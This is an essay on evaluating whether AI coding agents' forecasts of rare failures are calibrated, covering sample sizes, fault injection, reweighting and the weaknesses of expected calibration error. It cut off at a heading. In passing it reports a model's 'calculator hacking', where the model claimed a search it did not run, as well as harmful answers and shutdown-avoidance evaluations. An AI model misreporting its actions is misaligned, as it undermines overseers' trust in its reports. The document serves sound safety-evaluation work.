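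All of these tests compare totals, so the backwards agent from the invented example would pass them. To catch it, the company has to check the risky and safe changes separately, and each group needs enough failures of its own. Measuring the failure rate of the 10% group with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 900 risky changes. Since only one change in a hundred is risky, the company has to merge about 90,000 changes to get them. The same relative precision for the 0.1% group takes 99,900 safe changes. Merging about 101,000 changes would supply enough of both, with about 200 failures in total, to measure two points on the calibration curve.

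### Why absolute error is easy and relative error is hard

As failures get rarer, estimating their rate to within a given number of percentage points takes fewer predictions, but estimating it to within a given percentage of its true value takes more. With 10,000 predictions, the standard error of the observed failure rate is 0.5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, and 0.045 points if it is 0.2%. These errors are 1% and 22% of the true rates, respectively. If the true rate is *b*, the number of predictions needed is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*) for a given absolute error and to (1 − *b*)/*b* for a given relative error.

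An agent can therefore have a tiny absolute error without knowing anything. If the true outage rate is 0.2%, an agent that always answers 0% is off by only 0.2 percentage points. An agent that forecasts 0.1% is off by only 0.1 points, but over 10,000 changes its forecast implies 10 outages when about 20 should be expected.

Riley and colleagues show that the tolerance has a large effect on the required sample size. For an outcome that occurs half the time, they aim for an interval 0.2 wide around a ratio of 1, which requires 385 participants and about 193 events. At a base rate of 10%, the same width requires 3,461 participants and about 346 events. They suggest that this width may be too strict at that base rate, since it corresponds to an absolute difference of only one percentage point. An interval 0.7 wide, running from 0.71 to 1.41, needs only 294 participants and about 29 events. Its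 upper end corresponds to an absolute difference of 4.1 percentage points, which might still be small enough in some clinical settings.

That reasoning does not carry over to outages. An error of 4.1 points at a base rate of 0.2% would mean a true rate of 4.3%, more than 20 times the forecast. Keeping the original width of 0.2 would take about 192,000 predictions, more than most companies could collect for one agent. A better guide is whether an error would change a decision. With the 1% decision threshold used earlier, a company would treat a 0.2% risk and a 0.4% risk the same way, but it needs more precision for forecasts near 1%. Measuring the failure rate of changes rated at 1% with a standard error of 0.2 takes 2,475 such changes and about 25 failures. If the agent gives that rating to one change in fifty, the company has to merge about 124,000 changes to get that many.

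### The rules of 100 and 200 events

To test a risk model on new patients, medical researchers often use a rule of thumb instead of a formula and look for at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, trace this version of the rule to a 2005 study by Vergouwe and colleagues of how many events it would take to detect a given drop in a model's performance, such as a fall of 0.1 in AUC, with 80% power at the 5% level. Because the rule is based on detecting large changes in performance, it does not guarantee a precise estimate of calibration.

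Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, studied the question by resampling the records of more than two million patients from 364 general practices in the UK. They tested six models that predict heart disease or diabetes over ten years, and treated each model's performance on the full data as its true performance. They then drew random samples containing a fixed number of events, from 5 to 1,000, while keeping the proportion of events the same as in the full data. They drew 10,000 samples of each size and compared the results with the true performance.

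With 50 events, the average estimates were close to the truth, but individual samples varied widely. The c-index is a version of AUC for events that occur over time. For one heart-disease model, the c-index was within 5% of its true value in more than 80% of samples with 100 events. Measures of calibration needed considerably more events. The 95% intervals for the c-index became reliable as the number of events approached 200. Collins and colleagues concluded that a study needs at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

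Many published studies had far fewer events. Collins and colleagues cite a test of a model that predicts deaths after chest surgery, which included only eight deaths and reported a c-index of 0.95. Another study had a single event and reported a c-index of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

Even 200 events can be too few to assess calibration. In the resampling study, the full data showed that one heart-disease model overestimated risk for the highest-risk women, but samples with 1,000 events still did not show the full size of this error. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests with 50 to 800 expected events and found that estimating calibration precisely often required more than 200. Precision also depended on how widely the model's predictions were spread.

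The spread of the forecasts matters most for the calibration slope, which compares forecasts and outcomes on the log-odds scale. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. If an agent's forecasts are all similar, there is little to compare, and the slope is hard to estimate. The formula of Riley and colleagues gives very different requirements for two invented agents. The informed agent, whose forecasts are 10% and 0.1%, needs about 16,300 predictions and 33 failures to estimate the slope with an interval 0.3 wide. A calibrated agent that gives half its changes a 0.1% risk and the other half 0.3% needs about 377,000 predictions and 750 failures. Both have a base rate of about 0.2%, so a fixed rule of 100 failures would require more than the informed agent needs but far too few for the other agent.

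For this reason, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with Covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% do. Estimating the observed/expected ratio requires 423 patients, AUC 347 and the calibration slope 949, so the study should have at least 949 patients, about 408 of whom deteriorate. In the 2021 article, the example closest to rare software failures is a model for the failure of mechanical heart valves, with a base rate of 1.8%. The calibration slope again requires the largest sample, 9,835 patients and 177 events.

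Riley and colleagues also suggest checking a planned sample size by simulation. For an agent, the company would take a realistic set of forecasts, generate outcomes as if every forecast were correct, and draw the resulting calibration curve. Repeating this 100 or 200 times shows how much the curves vary by chance. In the Covid-19 example, the curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points across most of the range when samples had 100 events, and by 5 to 15 points when they had 408.

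These calculations need some idea of what the agent's forecasts will look like, which a company may not have for a new agent. A pilot run can supply it, and the pilot's predictions can count towards the final sample if the agent does not change.

### Correlated actions

The formulas so far assume that each change fails or succeeds independently of the others, but this is often untrue of agents' changes. An agent may make the same mistake in twenty repositories, or release several changes together just before a surge in traffic. Failures then cluster, which makes the record less informative.

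Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If changes come in batches of *m*, and the outcomes of any two changes in a batch have a correlation of *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of predictions by the design effect gives the number of independent predictions that would be equally informative. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A record of 49,900 predictions and 100 failures is therefore about as informative as 17,200 independent predictions and 34 failures. The standard error of the log ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.17, and the 95% interval for the ratio widens from 0.82–1.22 to 0.72–1.40. The company would need about 145,000 predictions to regain the original precision.

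For rare failures, a correlation of 0.1 means strong clustering. At a base rate of 0.2%, if one change in a batch fails, any other change in that batch has about a 10% chance of failing, 50 times the usual risk. With a correlation of 0.01, that chance is about 1.2%, and the design effect for batches of 20 is only 1.19. A company can estimate the correlation from its own records by checking how often failures occur together, although with few failures the estimate will be rough.

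Repeated runs of the same test are a more extreme case. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times on each of 100 tasks. Some tasks are much harder than others, so the outcomes of runs on the same task might have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 10.5, and the 2,000 runs give about as much information as 190 independent runs. Adding new tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones.

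### Errors that no sample can reveal

Some forms of miscalibration can't be detected even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent's forecasts are so precise, such as 0.21374%, that no two changes get the same one. The true risk might be zero for some of these forecasts and twice the forecast for others very close to them. Within any range of forecasts wide enough to contain several failures, the errors would cancel out and the agent would look calibrated.

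*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no test can rule this out if the relationship between forecasts and true risks can be any continuous function, including one that oscillates arbitrarily fast. For any sample size, a test that rejects calibrated forecasters 5% of the time will, in the worst case, miss miscalibration at least 95% of the time, so the company would do as well by rejecting one agent in twenty at random.

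The result does not apply to agents that use only a few forecast values. Dai and Wang's models, which used three values for most of their ratings, would be easy to test in this respect, because an evaluator can compare each value with the failure rate among the cases that received it. Rounding an agent's forecasts to a fixed set of values, such as 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, has the same advantage, provided the company also bases its decisions on the rounded forecasts.

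Another solution is to assume that true risk varies smoothly with the forecast. This is usually reasonable, since few people would expect changes rated at 0.21% to be safe and those rated at 0.22% to be dangerous. Under one common version of the assumption, Lee and colleagues' bound implies that the number of predictions needed to detect an average error of *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε*^2.5. To detect an error half as large, the company therefore needs about 5.7 times as many predictions.

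A third approach is to measure something easier. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. The paper proves that detecting a distance of *ε* takes a number of predictions proportional to 1/*ε*², and it gives an algorithm that achieves this. For several measures that group similar forecasts together, it proves that at least about 1/*ε*^2.5 predictions are needed.

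These bounds describe the worst case, and the example behind the 1/*ε*² limit uses forecasts close to 50%, where outcomes vary most. For an error of 0.1 percentage points, 1/*ε*² is a million. At a known base rate of 0.2%, the variance of each outcome is about 125 times smaller than at 50%, so the same absolute error takes about 125 times fewer predictions. But 0.1 points is half the base rate. A company that wants a relative error of 10% has to detect a difference of 0.02 points, which takes 25 times as many predictions.

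Forecasts can also lead to bad decisions when their distance to calibration is small, as Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*. Suppose, adapting their example, that a company takes precautions whenever an agent forecasts more than a 1% chance of failure. The agent forecasts 0.99% for every change that will fail and 1.01% for every change that will not. If 1% of changes fail, moving each forecast by about 0.01 percentage points would make the agent calibrated. Yet the company would take precautions for all the harmless changes and none of the harmful ones.

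Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error instead. It is the largest difference, across all possible ranges of forecasts, between observed and expected failures as a share of all actions. The company can estimate it without assuming smoothness, and the sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. They also prove that if a company acts whenever the forecast exceeds its threshold, its average loss is at most twice the cutoff error above what it could achieve with the best cut-off for those forecasts. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) introduces another measure, rankECE, and proves that it can be estimated reliably and can also provide guarantees for decisions.

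When failures are rare, however, such a guarantee can be too weak to help. The backwards agent has 10 failures among 100 changes for which it expected 0.1, so its cutoff error is 9.9 out of 10,000, or about 0.001, and the guarantee allows an excess loss of 0.002. On the scale that Rossellini and colleagues use, with a threshold of 1%, that is about the total loss of a company that never took any precautions. The guarantee is useful here only if the cutoff error is far below the base rate, but even with 10,000 changes, chance alone gives the observed failure rate a standard deviation of 0.00045.

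## Getting more failures to score against

If a company merges 100 changes a day and 0.2% of them cause outages, it will take about 16 months to see 100 outages. The company can gather evidence faster by counting milder failures, rerunning tasks, planting faults, oversampling known failures, investigating the changes most likely to have failed, or extrapolating from near misses. None of these methods directly measures the chance that a real change causes an outage, so each needs an extra assumption.

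### Milder failures as stand-ins

Failed tests, rollbacks and alerts are much more common than outages. If engineers roll back 3% of changes, the company sees 100 rollbacks in about five weeks and can check an agent's rollback forecasts against them. If engineers also roll back every change that causes an outage, the two risks are related by

P(outage) = P(rollback) × P(outage, given a rollback).

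If the last term were the same for every change, multiplying a calibrated rollback forecast by it would give a calibrated outage forecast.

Data from Meta suggest that the ratio of reverts to production incidents can vary a great deal. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically reviews low-risk changes and can merge some of them without a human reviewer. The 535,000 changes it had reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes but only a fiftieth of the incident rate, so they had about 17 times fewer incidents per revert. As a hypothetical example, suppose other changes have a 3% revert rate and a 0.2% incident rate, or 15 reverts per incident. RADAR's changes would then have rates of 1% and 0.004%. A forecast that assumed 15 reverts per incident would put their incident risk at 0.067%, about 17 times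 too high.

RADAR's selection rules probably explain part of this gap, because the system admits many changes using a risk score that Meta designed mainly to predict production incidents. But an agent good at spotting outage risk would create the same kind of gap between the changes it rated safe and the rest.

Failed tests are a weaker stand-in for outages, because a change that fails its tests normally doesn't reach users. Outages come from the faults that tests miss. An agent could forecast test failures perfectly and still fail to predict faults that appear only under heavy traffic.

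A company can't use another company's conversion rate either. *Look Before You Leap!* (2021) found that 540 of 600,000 changes caused major production issues, a rate of 0.09%. That is about half the outage rate at Meta and a fiftieth of the incident rate at Prime Video.

### Running the same task many times

An evaluator can restart an agent from the same saved state 10,000 times in a sandbox and count the failures. This gives a failure rate for a single task, which production records never provide. If the agent forecasts a 0.2% risk and 200 of the 10,000 runs fail, its forecast is ten times too low.

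The runs have to vary in the same way as the event the agent is forecasting. If the agent starts afresh on each run, it writes different code each time, so the failure rate is an average over the changes it might have written. That rate can test a forecast made before the work begins. To test a forecast about a finished change, the evaluator has to keep the code fixed and vary the traffic, the timing and the other changes it interacts with.

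Repeated runs uncover failures that single runs miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They also found that innocent rewordings could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one task may be a poor guide to the risk on a similar one.

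More runs reduce only some of the uncertainty about an agent's average failure rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the variance of an average over *N* tasks with *R* runs each:

variance = (1/*N*) × (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *R*).

Extra runs of the same task shrink only the second term. If two runs of the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, repeating the tasks can help at most as much as having 1/*ρ* times as many tasks. In the invented company from earlier, chance decides most failures, so *ρ* is about 0.05 and repetition could help as much as having up to 20 times as many tasks. If each change instead had either a bug that always caused a failure or no bug, *ρ* would be 1 and repetition would add nothing.

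*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Variation within tasks accounted for 34% of the variance, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.66. At that *ρ*, even unlimited runs per task would have given only about the same precision as running one and a half times as many tasks once each. Eight runs also give little information about rare failures. A task that the agent solved all eight times could still have a failure risk of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

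How evaluators summarise repeated runs can also hide rare failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For a task with a 0.2% chance of failure per attempt, pass@10 is practically 100%, pass^10 is 98%, and pass^500 is 37%.

All of this assumes that the sandbox behaves like production. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this assumption at OpenAI. The researchers took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next response, and used its rate of misbehaviour to predict the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator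 hacking", where the model used its browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

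Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in internal coding sessions. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

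### Planting faults

A tester can insert bugs into harmless changes and see whether the agent predicts a higher chance of failure. The result applies to production only if the planted bugs resemble natural ones. A planted bug such as a reversed comparison is probably easier to spot than a natural one caused by two sensible changes that fail only in combination.

Even realistic bugs create a problem for calibration, because the tester chooses how common they are. Suppose half the changes in a test contain a planted bug that causes a failure, and the agent becomes perfectly calibrated on this mixture. When it forecasts 80%, 80% of the changes fail. If *t* is the failure rate in the test and *b* is the base rate in production, the corresponding risk in production is given by

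production odds = test odds × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*)],

where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. An 80% forecast means odds of 4. With *t* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.002, the production odds are about 0.008, a risk of 0.8%. An agent that kept forecasting 80% in production would be too high by a factor of 100.

An agent calibrated for production would forecast 0.8% for the same changes, so in the test its forecasts would look 100 times too low. A company that picked the agent with the best calibration on planted faults would therefore pick the wrong one. The company can avoid this by telling the agents how common the planted faults are, or by converting their forecasts with the formula. The conversion is valid if failing changes in the test resemble failing changes in production, and the same is true of harmless changes.

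Testers can also inject faults, such as tool timeouts, into an agent's environment, as Rabanser and colleagues did to measure robustness. These tests estimate how often the agent fails when the fault occurs. If an agent fails 20% of data migrations when the database times out, and timeouts affect one real migration in 1,000, they add about 0.02 percentage points to the risk of failure. Adding these contributions gives the total risk only if the tester has thought of every important fault.

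### Samples enriched with known failures

Most companies already have a list of past outages. Suppose a company takes 100 changes that caused outages and adds 100 randomly chosen changes that did not. To make the sample represent all its changes, the company weights each change by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample. If 0.2% of all changes cause outages, each failure gets a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004 and each other change gets 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. The weighted share of failures is then 0.4 out of 200, or 0.2%.

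Without the weights, the informed agent from the invented example would look badly calibrated. Half of the 100 failures would have forecasts of 10% and the other half 0.1%, while nearly all the harmless changes would have forecasts of 0.1%. The forecasts would add up to about 5.2 expected failures, so the ratio of observed to expected failures would be about 19. The weights bring that ratio back to 1, but only if the company has the right base rate.

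| Base rate the company assumes | Weight of each failure | Weight of each other change | Observed/expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0.52 |
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 1.996 | 1.0 |
| 0.4% | 0.008 | 1.992 | 1.9 |

Every row uses the same sample and forecasts. The company chose how many failures to include, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Halving the assumed base rate roughly halves the ratio.

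The base rate has to come from a complete count of changes and failures, preferably a recent one. In Abreu and colleagues' data, 0.23% of changes caused severe faults in the training period, but only 0.17% did in the later test period. Weights based on the older rate would have overstated the observed/expected ratio by more than a third.

The enriched sample can still be used to measure ranking, because AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of failures. It estimates the same AUC as the full record would, provided the known failures are typical of all failures. If the list contains only outages serious enough for a formal review, the AUC applies only to those outages.

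Enriched samples are also useful for training. Abreu and colleagues resampled their training data to five harmless changes for every harmful one, and left their test data at the natural rate. By the odds formula above, a score of 50% from a model calibrated on the training mixture would correspond to a real risk of about 0.8%. This didn't matter because they used the scores only to rank changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* kept Prime Video's natural ratio of one risky change to 19 safe ones, so it didn't need weights. But after the researchers discarded uncertain labels, they had only 149 risky changes.

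Reweighting is impossible if nobody knows how likely each case was to enter the sample. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are production prompts on which models have misbehaved before. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Williams and colleagues found that results on the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for simulated deployment.

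Even with correct weights, estimates of calibration at high forecasts can be very uncertain. In the invented example, only about 0.9% of harmless changes have a forecast of 10%, so a random sample of 100 harmless changes has a 41% chance of including none of these. Every change in the sample with a 10% forecast would then be a failure, so the weighted failure rate at that forecast would be 100%. With one such harmless change the estimate would be 9.1%, and with two it would be 4.8%. The company would do better to sample more heavily from harmless changes with high forecasts.

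### Investigating the likeliest failures

Some outcomes take work to establish. An engineer may have to trace an alert to its source or replay a change in a sandbox, and the company can do this for only some changes. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that the ideal sample for estimating a defect rate would consist entirely of defective cases, but choosing it would require knowing in advance which cases are defective. Forecasts can substitute for that knowledge.

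Suppose the invented company's 10,000 changes include 20 failures, and it can investigate 1,000 of the changes. A random 1,000 would contain about 2 failures. If the company instead investigates all 100 changes that the informed agent rated at 10%, plus a random 900 of the other 9,900, it finds about 11 failures. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 11 because it represents 11 changes, by the same logic as when a company randomly lets some blocked changes through.

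| Changes investigated | Failures found, on average | Of these, failures with 10% forecasts | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| All 100 with 10% forecasts, 900 others | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The targeted sample gives a complete record for the 10% forecasts, but it improves the estimate of total failures much less. Half of all failures occur among the apparently safe changes, and there is a 39% chance that the sample of 900 contains none of those failures. The company would then estimate 10 failures when there were actually 20.

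*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) encountered a similar difficulty in measuring what share of rule violations in agents' transcripts an automated scanner caught. The researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. They still struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

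Every change needs some chance of selection, even when the agent forecasts a low probability of failure. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) instead samples only the highest-scoring examples for rare categories, on the grounds that these usually include the vast majority of true cases. In the invented company, that rule could miss half the failures. It would also hide an agent's overconfidence about a dangerous type of change, because the agent's low forecasts would keep those changes out of the sample.

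The company can also choose changes one at a time and use what it has learned so far to pick the next. *Active Testing* (2021) shows how to correct the resulting bias. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the weight for the *m*-th choice, when the company will label *M* of *N* changes and picked this one with probability *q*:

weight = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1].

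If every remaining change is equally likely to be picked, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. If a change is ten times as likely to be picked as it would be at random, its weight is about 0.1, as long as *M* is small compared with *N*. The weighted average of the agent's penalties, such as its Brier penalties, is an unbiased estimate of its average penalty over all *N* changes. Good selection probabilities make this estimate much more precise than random sampling, but poor ones can make it less precise.

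### Extrapolating from small evaluations

Some failures are too rare for any of these methods. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million simulated conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from evaluations in which they had not yet occurred.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, started with the probability that each query makes a model misbehave. Even a small probability is informative, because some queries come closer to causing misbehaviour than others. They converted each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and took the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They fitted a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extended the line to rarer queries.

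Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing misbehaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 4.6% chance of causing misbehaviour and the worst in 100,000 a 13% chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a success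 rate of 86%, which covers only forecasts from about 900 queries to 90,000. The method was more accurate on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

In these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. The deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations, whereas real models answer billions of queries.

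*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a later, less favourable test of the method. It used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of 2,050.

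Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons such forecasts can be far too low. The scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the evaluation may lack a rare kind of input that occurs in deployment. The second problem could easily affect a coding agent. If one change in 5,000 alters how a database stores payments, an evaluation of 500 changes will probably include none, and its highest scores will come from more ordinary work. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments.

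Other methods make the model fail more often and then correct for it. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to get matching results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* reverses the effect of safety training until failures are common, measures how quickly they become rarer as the effect returns, and extrapolates back to the original model. In one coding test, the failure was an insecure comparison of secret tokens. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, but it requires the model's full word probabilities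 before and after training.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. It breaks the path to a rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would give one in a billion.

All of these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, but none of them collects forecasts from the model, so they can't show whether an agent's own forecasts are right. At most, a company could compare an estimated failure rate with the average of the agent's forecasts for the same tasks. If the estimate were accurate to within a factor of three, the comparison could show that the forecasts were ten times too low on average, but not that they were half what they should be.

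## Why expected calibration error misleads when failures are rare

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual way to express calibration as a single number. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins of similar forecasts and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of changes that failed. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*) × |*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|,

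where *n* is the number of forecasts, *n*ᵢ the number in bin *i*, *f*ᵢ their average and *y*ᵢ the failure rate in that bin.

The backwards agent from the invented example used only two forecasts, so each can have its own bin. It gave 100 changes a 0.1% risk, and 10% of them failed, a gap of 0.099. It gave the other 9,900 a 0.2% risk, and 0.1% of them failed, a gap of 0.001. Its ECE is 0.01 × 0.099 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00198.

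When forecasts take many values, the evaluator has to choose the bins. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and equal-mass bins each hold the same number of forecasts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers use 15 equal-width bins. The table gives the ECE of all five invented agents, assuming that failures match the true risks exactly.

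| Agent | ECE, one bin per forecast value | ECE, ten equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Informed | 0 | 0 |
| Hundredfold too low | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Backwards | 0.0020 | 0 |

### Bad forecasters get small numbers

The agent that always answers 0% has an ECE of 0.002, which looks excellent even though the agent never examines a change. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a median calibration error six times as high, 0.012, in a benchmark built from 176 classifiers that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

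When failures are rare, any agent with low forecasts has a low ECE. The gap in a bin can't exceed its average forecast plus its failure rate, so ECE can't exceed the overall average forecast plus the base rate. If both are 0.2%, the worst possible ECE is 0.004. At that base rate, a company that accepted any agent with an ECE below 0.01 would accept every agent whose forecasts averaged less than 0.8%.

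Dividing ECE by the base rate makes the scale easier to read. The always-zero agent then scores 1, meaning its average error is as large as the risk it was supposed to estimate. But this doesn't correct the errors from small samples and the choice of bins.

### Calibrated agents appear miscalibrated

Suppose an agent forecasts 10,000 changes, each with a true risk of 0.2%. Its forecasts are all very close to 0.2%, but no two are identical, so an evaluator can sort them into ten equal-mass bins of 1,000. A bin will contain two failures on average, but only 27% of bins will contain exactly two. The number of failures in a bin differs from two by 1.08 on average, so the agent's expected ECE is about 1.08/1,000, or 0.0011. This is more than half the base rate, even though the agent's true calibration error is practically zero.

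This happens because ECE counts every gap as positive, so a bin with one failure too many and a bin with one too few both raise the score. More data reduces the bias, but slowly. To reduce it to a tenth of the base rate with ten bins, the company would need about 64 failures per bin, or roughly 320,000 changes.

The bias also makes real errors hard to detect. An agent that forecasts 0.1% for the same changes, half the true risk, has an expected ECE of about 0.0013. That is only 0.0002 more than the calibrated agent's, whereas the calibrated agent's ECE varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.0003. A simple test comparing total failures with the sum of the forecasts would detect the error 84% of the time using the same 10,000 changes.

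Using more bins makes the bias worse:

| Equal-mass bins | Average failures per bin | Expected ECE, calibrated agent | Expected ECE, always-zero agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |

The always-zero agent's forecasts are never above the observed failure rate, so its ECE always equals the share of changes that failed and has no upward bias. With 50 or more bins, its ECE is lower than the perfectly calibrated agent's. If a bin contains λ failures on average and λ is at most 1, the calibrated agent's expected ECE is 2*e*^(−λ) times the base rate. This exceeds the base rate, which is the always-zero agent's expected ECE, when λ is below 0.69. At a 0.2% base rate, that means bins of fewer than about 350 changes. More than half of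 such bins contain no failures, so a forecast of 0% has the smallest average gap from the observed rate.

Roelofs and colleagues measured the same bias in simulations. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, used the curves to generate data with a known calibration error, and compared that error with the ECE computed from the data. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 15 equal-width bins and 5,000 forecasts, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could be off by two percentage points. With 200 forecasts, an ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's forecasts were distributed. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins.

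They also tested how often ECE fails to reveal a miscalibrated model, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. Detecting an error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 forecasts, and with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were detectable. These figures come from forecasts distributed evenly between 0 and 1, so they don't apply directly to rare failures. If an agent forecast a 2.2% risk for each of 1,000 changes and the true risk was 0.2%, the forecasts would imply 22 failures and about two would occur, so 1,000 changes would be enough to reveal the error. But the errors that matter at a 0.2% base rate are much smaller, often a tenth of a percentage point or less.

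The bias can also lead researchers to choose a worse recalibration method. Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts to match observed frequencies, and researchers often use ECE to choose the method. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the method with the lowest estimated true error for only three of the ten image classifiers. Choosing by a less biased estimator that Roelofs and colleagues propose gave it for seven.

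### Samples without failures reverse the ranking

With 1,000 changes and a base rate of 0.2%, there is a 13.5% chance that nothing fails. An agent that always forecasts zero then gets a perfect ECE of 0, while an agent that correctly forecasts 0.2% gets 0.002. If there is one failure, which happens 27% of the time, and all the forecasts share one bin, both agents get 0.001. The calibrated agent gets a lower ECE only when there are at least two failures, which happens in 59% of samples.

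Dividing the 1,000 changes into ten equal-mass bins makes this far worse. The calibrated agent's gap is 0.2 percentage points larger than the always-zero agent's in a bin of 100 changes with no failures, and 0.2 points smaller in a bin with at least one. The calibrated agent therefore gets the better score only if at least six of the ten bins contain failures. The whole sample contains only two failures on average, so this happens in only about 0.4% of samples.

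### Errors cancel within a bin

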